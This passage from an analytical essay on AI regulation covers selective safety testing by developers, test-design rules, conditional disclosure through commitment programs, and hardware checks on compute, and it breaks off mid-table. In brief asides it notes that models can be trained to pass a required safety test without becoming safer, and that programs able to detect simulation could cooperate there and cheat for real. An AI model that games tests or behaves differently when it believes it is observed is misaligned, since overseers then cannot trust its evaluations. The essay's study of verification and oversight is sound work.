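A developer can avoid bad evidence by not running the test. Suppose a release is worth 1 to a developer whose model has a serious flaw with probability 0.4. The developer doesn't know whether the flaw exists but could find out for free. A law punishes developers that knowingly release a flawed model, severely enough to deter them. If the developer tests, it can release the model only when there is no flaw, so its expected payoff is 0.6. If it doesn't test, it can always release the model and gets 1. Even if it could fix the flaw at a cost of 0.3, its expected payoff from testing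 would be only 0.88.

Penalising the flaw, whether or not the developer knew about it, removes this advantage. If releasing a flawed model brings an expected penalty of *x*, a developer that doesn't test expects 1 − 0.4*x*. It therefore does better by testing when *x* is above 1, or above 0.3 if it can fix the flaw. California's good-faith exemption has the opposite effect.

The regulator's standard of proof also affects what developers try to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender that secretly chooses what to learn. If the sender can prove something better than what the receiver already believes, it ends up revealing everything it learns, and it can influence the decision only by choosing what not to learn. In the paper's model, the receiver does best when the sender can prove only the very best news, because the sender then learns the whole truth.

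In the approval example, as with the earlier safety certificate, a developer that can prove its model has a 2/3 chance of being safe has no reason to learn more. If the only thing it can prove is that the model is certainly safe, it investigates fully. But this assumes that investigation is free and can establish whether the model is safe. If nobody can prove that a model is certainly safe, a regulator that insists on that proof will approve nothing.

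### Three rules for testing

A regulator can require developers to disclose every result, make them register tests in advance, or require particular tests. With the test from the start of this section, these rules have the following effects:

| Rule | Safe developers approved | Unsafe developers approved | Regulator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; developer shows the best of ten hidden tests | 0% | 0% | 0 |
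| One registered test | 90% | 20% | 0.380 |
| Disclosure of every result; developer can stop at any point, up to ten tests | Nearly 100% | 24% | 0.405 |
| Three required tests, with two passes needed | 97% | 10% | 0.500 |
| Ten required tests, with six passes needed | 99.8% | 0.6% | 0.594 |

Disclosing every result removes the incentive to gamble. In the two-project example, a developer that must show whatever proof it gets expects 4 from the sure project and 3 from the gamble, so it chooses the sure project.

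However, this rule lets the developer choose when to stop. After one pass, the regulator's belief is 0.87. A failure on the next test would lower it to 0.46, so the developer doesn't take that test. A developer that fails the first test keeps testing until its record is good enough. In an early version of *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Herresthal (2020) shows that a developer whose tests are observable may stop even when further tests could benefit both sides. In the 2022 version, she finds that hidden testing can leave both sides better off.

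Mandatory disclosure can stop a developer from testing. Take the earlier cautious developer, which values a release of *a* at √*a*, and suppose it can learn the right level *t* only by running a free test. If the law makes it publish any result, silence shows that it hasn't tested, so the regulator allows a release of 0.5. That release is worth 0.71 to the developer, while testing is worth 0.67 on average, so it doesn't test and the regulator learns nothing. If disclosure is optional, the developer can test in secret and publish only a good result, so it always tests. The regulator then treats silence as concealment and learns every result through unraveling.

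Registering tests in advance stops a developer from presenting its best attempt as its only one. It works best when the developer can't already have run the test. For example, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its method on 25 March 2026, then applied it to six models released later. A regulator could similarly require a developer to register its safety tests before it finishes training a model.

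According to *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reporting practices varied considerably between developers. It recommends that developers publicly register, in advance, an indicative set of results that would show that a model is substantially riskier than expected.

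Registration doesn't reveal tests that a company leaves off the register, and the company may fail to report the results of tests that are on it. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had a legal duty to report results in 2018 and 2019. Only 41% of the trials met the one-year deadline. Registration can also hold back useful work if developers must file a new plan before following up a surprising result. The regulator should therefore allow unplanned tests but label them as unplanned.

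**Requiring particular tests** prevents the developer from avoiding an unwelcome subject or ending testing early, but it is the most expensive rule. Moving from one test to ten raises the regulator's payoff by 0.214, so the nine extra tests are worthwhile only if they cost less than about 0.024 each. More than half of that gain comes from the first two extra tests.

Developers can also train their models specifically to pass a required test. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from the site Chatbot Arena. When that data's share of the training set rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. A model trained for a safety test in the same way could pass it without becoming much safer. The regulator can make this harder by publishing the subject and the pass mark but keeping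 the questions secret and replacing them regularly.

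## Exchanging binding commitments when inspection exposes secrets

A regulator that requires tests or reads a developer's files may see much more than it needs. To prove that its safeguards work, a developer may have to reveal its model's weights, training methods that rivals would like to copy, or a weakness that an attacker could use. A developer that has complied with every rule may refuse inspection solely to protect this information.

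In the approval example, suppose a safe developer can prove that it is safe only by opening its systems. If it does, there is a 30% chance that its secrets leak or that the regulator uses them against it, and it would then lose 5. A safe developer would expect to lose 1.5 to win an approval worth 1, so it stays silent even though it has proof. The regulator can't tell it from an unsafe developer and refuses both, so everyone gets 0. If the chance of harm were 10%, a safe developer would open its systems for an expected net gain of 0.5, and the regulator's expected payoff would be 0.6.

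A regulator's promise to be careful is a soft statement. The developer wants to open its systems only if the regulator can use what it sees only for the approval decision. The regulator won't accept that limit unless the developer has to show everything relevant, so each side's commitment depends on the other's.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose the developer can show all its files or hold some back. The regulator can use the files only to check compliance, or it can also use them to write stricter rules. In this table, the developer's payoff comes first:

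| | Regulator only checks compliance | Regulator also writes stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shows everything | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Developer holds files back | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 1 by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that the two sides can reach 2 each if they submit computer programs to act for them and each program can read the other. This relies on John von Neumann's point, made in the 1940s, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Both sides submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and doesn't cooperate otherwise. The texts match, so each side gets 2. If one side submits anything else, the other side's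 program doesn't cooperate, and the deviating side gets at most 1. This works even if the two sides will never meet again.

Tennenholtz extends the result to any game with a finite number of players and actions. The shared program lists what each player should do and, for each player who might deviate, how the others should punish it. The outcomes that such programs can support must meet two conditions:

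- **Feasible:** the players can produce the payoffs by some choice of actions.
- **Individually rational:** each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the table, that is 1 for each side.

The players can be institutions as well as computers. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that a company can read another company's by-laws. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives the example of Pennsylvania, which exempts people who live in another state from its income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt that state's residents in return, so each state needs a law that depends on the other's.

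### Promises that contradict each other

Conditional promises can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Conditional promises can also leave the outcome undetermined. If a developer promises to open its systems if the regulator accepts limits, and the regulator promises to accept limits if the developer opens its systems, both promises are kept whether both parties act or neither does.

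Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's *commitment device* (the text of its commitment), not on what the other side ends up doing. "We will match any posted price" qualifies because the posted price is part of the competitor's advertisement. Every pair of devices then leads to exactly one outcome. Players can also decline to commit and play the game as usual.

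They prove that, in any game with two players and finitely many actions, conditional commitments can support every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what it can secure alone. This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem, because it includes outcomes that the players reach by a joint lottery. In one of their examples, each player can fight or give way:

| | Other player fights | Other player gives way |
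|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Give way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would like to toss a coin to decide who gives way, which would give each an average of 5. If each chose separately at random, the best they could both get would be 3.125, because they would sometimes both fight or both give way.

The players don't need a trusted person to toss the coin. Each player's device specifies three things: the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action in case the other device specifies a different lottery. If the lotteries match, the players add their numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The first player could then fight if the result is below 0.5, and the second player if it is higher. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result. A developer and a regulator could use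 the same method to choose which files an inspector reads, so that neither could steer the choice.

### When one side has private information

So far, both sides know everything that matters, but commitments can sometimes convey private information by themselves. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a treasure lies at one of three places, and two players have to meet there to dig it up. One player lives at each of the first two places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at her own home. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two times in three. They always find it if each can choose between two commitment devices. A "stubborn" device keeps her at home, while a "flexible" one sends her to the other player's home if the other is stubborn, or to the third place if both are flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at her home and the flexible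 one otherwise.

The players have no reason to mislead each other, since both want the treasure. A safe developer and an unsafe one both want approval, so an unsafe developer would submit whatever device a safe one submits. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013), the players choose their conditional commitments after learning their own types. The payoffs they can reach must be feasible and must also meet two further conditions:

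- **Interim individually rational:** each type of each player expects at least what it could secure against the others' punishment, given that it knows its own type but not theirs. The same punishment has to work against every type.
- **Incentive compatible:** no type gains by passing itself off as another.

The second condition limits statements, so the regulator in the approval example still does best by refusing everyone. Binding commitments alone don't help a regulator that can't tell what kind of developer it is dealing with.

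### Disclosing only to those who have committed

DiGiovanni and Clifton remove the second condition by adding evidence. In their model, each device controls what its owner does and also whom its owner shows its private information to, and both can depend on the other players' devices. A player can keep its information private, but it can't disclose a false type. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that every feasible and interim individually rational payoff is then an equilibrium, whether or not it is incentive compatible. The proof runs as follows:

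1. The players pick a target plan that says what each should do for every combination of types.
2. Each submits a device that discloses its type to every player using the agreed device, and to nobody else. The device follows the plan if everyone has submitted the agreed device, and otherwise punishes.
3. If everyone does this, all the players learn each other's types, so they have the information they need to follow the plan.
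4. If one player submits something different, the others still disclose to each other, so they can coordinate a punishment. They tell the deviating player nothing, so it has to respond without knowing their types.
5. By interim individual rationality, the punishment leaves every type of deviating player with no more than the plan would have given it. The others therefore don't need to know its type, and it has no reason to deviate.

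Incentive compatibility is no longer required because no player reports its type. An unsafe developer may prefer the treatment a safe one gets, but if it submits the agreed device, the device discloses that the developer is unsafe. If it submits a different device, the regulator treats it as a deviator. In the approval example, the regulator refuses approval in both cases.

Conversely, no equilibrium can give a type less than it could secure by itself, because that type would submit a different device. So the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational.

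Two features of the disclosure matter here, namely whether a player can make it conditional and whether it can reveal part of its information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, sets out what is sufficient for an equilibrium in each case. All four cases assume that players can make their actions conditional on each other's devices, and all four require payoffs to be feasible and interim individually rational. The table shows what else they require:

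| | Players can reveal everything or nothing | Players can also reveal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure can be conditional | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Disclosure can't be conditional | Full unraveling or incentive compatibility | Full unraveling, or incentive compatibility given what unraveling has already revealed |

Conditional disclosure is unnecessary when silence looks so bad that everyone discloses, which is called unraveling. Unraveling can fail when a player has to reveal something harmful along with the good news.

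### An inspection that would reveal a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this failure with an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, in which two countries are close to war. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a territory whose total value is 1. If Country 2 rejects the offer, they fight and the winner takes the whole territory. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks Country 2's army is equally likely to be strong or weak. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

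A strong country 2 can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it rejects any smaller share. A weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 therefore has two sensible offers:

- If it offers 0.6, both types accept, and it keeps 0.4.
- If it offers 0.2, only the weak type accepts. Country 1 keeps 0.8 half of the time, and the other half it fights a strong opponent and expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Its average is 0.5.

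Country 1 makes the low offer, so war follows whenever country 2 is strong. It would make the higher offer only if it thought country 2 was strong with probability above 2/3.

Could binding commitments keep the peace without evidence? A weak country 2 could copy anything a strong one said, so both types would have to get the same share. A strong country 2 would need at least 0.6, which would leave country 1 with 0.4. By fighting every time, country 1 would also average 0.4, so this peace is only just possible. If a strong opponent were any less likely, no single split could prevent war. (These figures ignore the weak point described next.)

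Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two equally likely places contains its weak point. Suppose that if country 1 launches a surprise attack on the right place, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.2, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.1. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, since it would lose 0.025 on average, but it would attack if an inspection showed it where to strike. A strong country 2 that let inspectors in would get and accept an offer of 0.6, then lose 0.2 in the attack, leaving it with 0.4. It expects 0.6 from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead.

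With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and a weak one gets 0.3, and the rest goes to country 1. Neither type of country 2 would do better by fighting. If country 1 submitted any other device, country 2 would keep the inspectors out and reject every offer, and country 1 would average 0.4 instead of 0.5.

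| Arrangement | Strong country 2 gets | Weak country 2 gets | Country 1 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.6, by fighting | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Inspection without conditions | 0.6, by refusing it and fighting | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Peace through commitments without evidence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Conditional disclosure | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Proof of strength alone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last row shows that country 2 doesn't need conditional disclosure if it can prove its strength without revealing the weak point. A strong country 2 would give that proof, be offered 0.6 and accept. If country 2 stayed silent, country 1 would infer that it was weak and offer it 0.2.

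Only country 1 benefits from peace gained this way. A strong country 2 gets no more than it would from fighting, so it would refuse to disclose if disclosure harmed it even slightly, unless country 1 offered slightly more than 0.6. Ali and colleagues studied this problem, in which full disclosure lets the other side take the gain. With conditional disclosure, country 2 can demand a better share in exchange for its proof.

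DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network may lack cleanly separated parts, in which case sharing it to prove one thing also exposes others that an opponent can exploit. Still, a regulator should check whether narrower evidence would be enough before it designs an exchange of commitments. If a developer can show that its safeguards blocked an attack without revealing how they work, the exchange is unnecessary.

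### What the theory takes for granted

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and ability to commit that their model requires. They offer the model as an ideal standard.

Each side has to be able to read the other's commitment device and know that the device controls what the other side does. A developer could read a regulator's written procedure and still doubt that officials follow it. Reading a device can also expose secrets, because a program's source code may contain the information that its owner wants to withhold until the other side commits. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building programs in separate modules, so that a player can reveal its strategy without revealing its private information.

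**The devices in these proofs cooperate only with exact copies.** A regulator's program would punish a developer whose program contained one extra comma. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to the other program's behaviour. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. When two such programs play each other, the chance of unconditional cooperation eventually ends what would otherwise be an endless chain of simulations.

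DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this method to games with private information, but in their version a player can gain slightly by deviating. The gain is at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%. Their programs must also be unable to tell whether they are in a simulation, or they could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

**Peters and Szentes object to making cooperation possible by adding a special "reciprocal" contract to the permitted list.** If a theorist allows only fixed contracts and that one, it is no surprise that the players can sign it and cooperate. Peters and Szentes want the broadest possible set of contracts, with reciprocity as something players can write for themselves. They use a formal language in which every contract has a number and can refer to the numbers of other contracts, as well as its own. They show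 that players can write a reciprocal contract in this language without a special term for it. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, explain that others had restricted the available contracts to avoid an infinite regress.

According to the published version of the paper (Peters and Szentes, 2012), players using broader contracts can still generally achieve less than a central mechanism designer could. DiGiovanni and Clifton attribute part of the difference between those results and their own to disclosure. Under Peters and Szentes's contracts, players disclose their private information unconditionally, so a player that wants to punish a cheat has already revealed its own.

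**Nobody may revoke a commitment after seeing the evidence.** Suppose country 1's commitment holds with probability *h*. If it fails, country 1 offers only 0.6 and attacks the weak point, leaving a strong country 2 with 0.4. Admitting the inspectors is worth 0.7*h* + 0.4(1 − *h*) to country 2, which is at least 0.6 only if *h* is at least 2/3. The more damaging the secret, the more reliable the commitment must be. If an attack lowered country 2's payoff by 1 instead of 0.2, the commitment would have to hold with a probability of at least 91%.

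In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016), players can still reject a contract after they have exchanged information. That is closer to a regulator's position, because a government can usually change its own rules.

Repeated dealings can only partly replace binding commitments. When nobody has private information, the two can support the same outcomes. But *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* finds that, with private information, an infinitely repeated game may have no equilibrium in cases where binding commitments could produce cooperation.

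**Both sides have to agree on what the evidence means.** Suppose country 1 inspects country 2's strong army and concludes that country 2 would win a war with probability 0.45, while country 2 still believes 0.7. Country 1 would give up at most 0.55 to avoid a war, and country 2 would insist on 0.6, so they would fight despite full disclosure. They cannot avoid war here if their estimates differ by more than 0.2, their combined loss from fighting. A regulator and a developer could also read the same test logs and disagree about how dangerous the model is.

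**The two sides have to settle on the same plan.** Conditional disclosure could also support peace with a share of 0.6 for a strong country 2 and 0.2 for a weak one, which would give country 1 the whole benefit. If one country submits a device for that plan and the other submits a device for a 0.7 share, the devices don't match and both sides punish. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think people who can talk beforehand are fairly likely to agree on one.

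A developer and a regulator can talk to each other, and a court can usually enforce what they sign. An ordinary contract may therefore be enough, provided the court can tell when one of them has broken it.

### What could bind a regulator

The theorems assume that some device stops the regulator from misusing what it learns. In practice, the choice of device depends on which secret it has to protect.

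A *secure room* lets inspectors examine files on machines they can't copy from. This protects a model's weights well, because they can fill hundreds of gigabytes, far more than anyone can memorise. It protects a training method less well, and it hardly protects a weakness that is just a short prompt an inspector can remember.

An AI inspector's memory of a developer's secrets could be erased after the inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine AI agents placing copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies can report only what the agents' devices permit. If a copy tries to send out something that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents. A regulator could similarly put a testing model in a box with the developer's files, receive a verdict of "pass" or "fail", and have the box erase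 everything else. This would still require the regulator to trust the verdict and the developer to trust the box.

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, since a detailed measurement of a warhead could reveal its design. British and Norwegian researchers built a prototype that measures radiation from a closed container and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

*Limited-purpose access* gives inspectors only what they need to answer one question. For example, they can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests by sending it prompts, without seeing its weights. An agency can also keep its inspectors apart from the staff who write rules, so that the rule writers learn that a developer passed but not how easily. This eases the developer's fear that a good result will become next year's minimum standard. The separation is hard to prove, however, because inspectors and rule writers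 may still talk to each other.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* are cryptographic proofs that show a claim is true without revealing anything else. In the standard illustration, a developer claims that two balls are different colours, but they look the same to a colour-blind inspector. The inspector hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and the developer says whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, the developer could only guess, and would be right half of the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the inspector is convinced that the colours differ, without having learned what they are.

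A developer could use a proof of this kind to show that a secret model gave safe answers to at least 90% of the regulator's test prompts. It would first have to commit to a specific model without revealing it. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple way to commit to a secret choice. The player publishes a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes, depending on the choice. Nobody else can practically work out which, but the player can later prove it by revealing the factors. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights serves the same purpose, since the developer can't later substitute a different model.

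The proof would establish only the test score. It wouldn't show that the test measures safety, or that the sealed model is the one customers use. Showing which model customers use may require evidence from the computing hardware. Producing the proof also takes much more computation than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

Each yes-or-no answer reveals a little, so a series of them can reveal a secret almost exactly. In the earlier spending example, a regulator could ask a company to prove whether the most it would spend on safeguards is above ½, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above ¼ or ¾, and so on. After seven proofs, the regulator would know the amount to within 1% and could demand nearly all of it. A regulator that commits to learning only the answer must therefore also commit to a limit on the number of questions.

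*Legal limits on use* can cover secrets that people remember. US aviation rules, for example, bar the Federal Aviation Administration from basing penalties on the safety reports that pilots send to NASA's reporting system, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could let officials use an inspection to decide whether one model can be released, but not to set stricter requirements for the next.

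A rule against misusing what an inspection reveals binds only if somebody can detect a breach. An agency that has seen one developer block 99% of attacks could set 99% as the minimum and say that it got the figure elsewhere. The state could promise compensation for misuse, but a developer that loses 5 from each breach and can prove only 40% of breaches would need 12.5 for each proven one to cover its losses.

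Logs of what inspectors looked at would make breaches easier to prove, but they can also reveal how officials test a model. If the European Commission uses its power to turn off a provider's logging, it removes evidence the provider might later need to show that officials went beyond their purpose. A third party could keep the log instead and release it only if a court asked for it.

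## What computing hardware can prove or enforce

Many of these arrangements need an instrument that neither side can falsify. The chips that train and run AI models could serve as one, because a developer can't work without them and a large training run needs too many to hide easily.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, one chip would need about 2.9 million days to reach the threshold. A developer could reach it in 29 days with 100,000 chips or in 290 days with 10,000, and even 10,000 chips draw about 10 megawatts.

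Officials can also count chips where they are made. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Algorithms and training data are much harder to count because anyone who has them can easily copy them.

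So far, governments have relied on developers' own reports of how much computing they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check these reports.

### Proving and preventing

A chip could sign a record of how many operations it has performed, or it could stop working after a set number. The signed record is evidence. A developer can still exceed a limit on operations, but it can't then produce a signed record showing that it complied. The automatic stop is a commitment, because the developer can't exceed the limit even if it later wants to.

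Hardware that enforces a limit must be able to apply the rule by itself. A chip can count operations, but it can't measure whether a model is dangerous, so a limit on operations will stop some harmless training and allow some harmful training. If the hardware only provides evidence, officials can judge the danger themselves, but the evidence may reach them too late.

### Attestation of the chip and its software

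An *attestation* is a signed report by a chip about itself or the software it is running. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with that key.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only software that carries an approved signature, and it computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The regulator sends a random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old report.
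4. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint together. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.

A valid attestation report proves that a chip holding a particular key loaded software with a particular fingerprint. If the fingerprint also covers a model's weights, the report can show that customers are using the model that the regulator tested. A zero-knowledge proof of a test score doesn't show this. The report doesn't show whether the model is safe or what the developer's other chips are doing.

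The H100 already has a built-in key and can produce such reports. But Ansari notes that the protected mode on existing AI chips didn't yet work for jobs that use several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. Frontier training runs use thousands of chips, so for now attestation is better suited to confirming that a developer ran a particular safety test on one chip.

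A regulator can learn something without evidence from the chip, because cloud companies already record how much power and network capacity each job uses. Ansari describes software that used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time about every kind of job, and 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs are AI training. It will flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 other jobs, so only 16% of flagged jobs will be AI training. A flag therefore proves little by itself, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask for evidence. The tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software on users who disguise their work.

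### Location checks by signal delay

To check where a chip is, a server at a known place sends it a random number and times how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals through the air cover nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use a limit of 1,500 km for the same round trip. The chip's owner can add delay, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than that.

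Bloomberg recently reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that they had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, however good its connection. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds would have ruled out Shanghai, which the shipping records could not do because they showed only where the servers went first.

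Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne (2024) that a worldwide network for this method would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

A chip that doesn't reply to a check may be in the wrong country or switched off. Suppose that smugglers have diverted 1% of chips and that those chips never reply, while 2% of the others are offline at any given check. After one missed check, the probability that a chip has been diverted is 34%. After a second, it is 96%, if the two checks are far enough apart that an ordinary fault would have been repaired.

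A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip could rent time on one in Malaysia, and the chip would pass every check. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address this loophole.

### Training logs and random re-runs

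In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a developer had trained a model. It builds on "proof of learning", an earlier method by Jia and colleagues, and has four steps:

1. During training, the chips save regular snapshots of the model's weights and send fingerprints of them to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. The developer provides a log of the training data and settings it used between snapshots.
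3. Inspectors choose segments of the log at random. For each one, they start from the first snapshot and repeat the training that the developer says it did.
4. They compare the result with the next snapshot, allowing for small differences in how chips round numbers.

If 1% of segments are false, each random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. This chance barely depends on the length of the run. If the run has 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the work.

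Random checks are much worse at finding false segments when there are few of them. If 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks find one only 26% of the time, and they would almost certainly miss a single false segment among 100,000. A developer that taught its model one forbidden skill in a short final stage of training might well escape detection.

Inspectors can use the same arithmetic to decide how many chips to check. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for an undeclared run, inspectors who read the logs of 300 random chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in that run.

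A log that passes these checks is strong evidence that the declared data and methods produced the declared model, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. The log also contains secrets. Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for checking the log privately and suggested re-running the segments on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust. He left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future research, and Ansari still considers this method to be at the research stage.

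### Limits on links between clusters

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. A manufacturer could allow fast links within an approved group of chips and only slow links outside it, which would keep a developer from joining several groups into one large cluster. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit outside links to less than 1 gigabyte a second.

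Suppose two groups train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange 2 terabytes of updates after every training step. Over a single link of 1 gigabyte a second, each exchange takes about 33 minutes, which would make training impractically slow. If the groups exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the delay averages 4 seconds a step.

Developers are already learning to train models with less communication between chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are far larger, but a limit on communication between chips that works today may not work by the time chips with that limit built in reach data centres. Ansari rates these built-in limits as speculative. Limits on cluster size that rely on equipment outside the chips could be ready sooner.

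### Licences that expire

A chip could also require regular permission to keep working:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of, say, 10²¹ operations and counts down as it works.
2. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number, which the developer sends to the regulator.
3. If the regulator agrees to renew the licence, it signs the number. The chip checks the signature and restores the allowance.
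4. Without a valid signature, the chip stops or slows down. In a version from the research organisation RAND, it falls to 1% of its normal performance.

At the speed assumed earlier, an allowance of 10²¹ operations per chip lasts about 29 days. A developer with 10,000 chips could therefore perform at most 10²⁵ operations between renewals, a tenth of California's threshold, but one with 100,000 chips could reach the threshold without renewing. The regulator has to know how many chips the developer has in order to set the allowance.

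In 2024, James Petrie proposed building thousands of small locks into each chip, so that disabling one would leave the others in place. Ansari calculates that 10,000 locks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock by licence, but nobody has built a working version of these locks that could withstand an owner determined to break them.

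### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues (2025) proposed a more ambitious device, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. It adds a second processor that handles all data going into or out of the AI chip. A sealed enclosure protects the processor and the chip, and if anyone breaks it open, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip. The device is flexible because the parties can change the rules it applies without replacing the hardware.

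A FlexHEG could sign records of what a chip did and block work that broke a rule. Its most interesting use may be proving that something did not happen. Suppose 10,000 chips perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days, and the developer's verified logs account for 99% of them. Any undeclared training on those chips must have used at most 3.5 × 10²³ operations, nearly 300 times below California's threshold. This method cannot prove that a model has no jailbreak, because there is no fixed total of possible prompts to account for.

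The same device could in principle carry out the conditional disclosures that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe. It would release a developer's information only after confirming that the regulator's device was bound by the agreed limits.

It remains a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and how complex their rules can be. They say strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has yet published measurements of how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

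### What the evidence can distinguish

The table shows which signed reports each of seven types of developer could produce if nobody has tampered with the devices, the approved software is ordinary training software, and the log covers only the training that the developer declares.

| Developer | Approved software | Permitted location | Log that survives re-runs | Count that matches its declarations |
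|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every rule and has a safe model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs unapproved software | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has moved its chips to a barred country | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has falsified its training log | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Has trained an undeclared model on the same chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rents its chips to a barred customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
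| Follows every rule but has a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the four reports exposes a violation that the other three would not. A developer can present all four together as its maximal evidence, so the regulator gains nothing by asking for one at random. But the last two developers can produce all the evidence that the first can, so the regulator needs customer records and safety tests to tell them apart. Those come from the other sources of evidence described earlier.

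Link limits and expiring licences reduce what the developers in this table's rows can do, but they add no columns to it. A developer whose licence allows 10²⁵ operations can still train an undeclared model, but only a smaller one.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale. "Near-term" means that it needs engineering but no basic research.

| Mechanism | Proves or prevents | What exists | Ansari's rating |
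|---|---|---|---|
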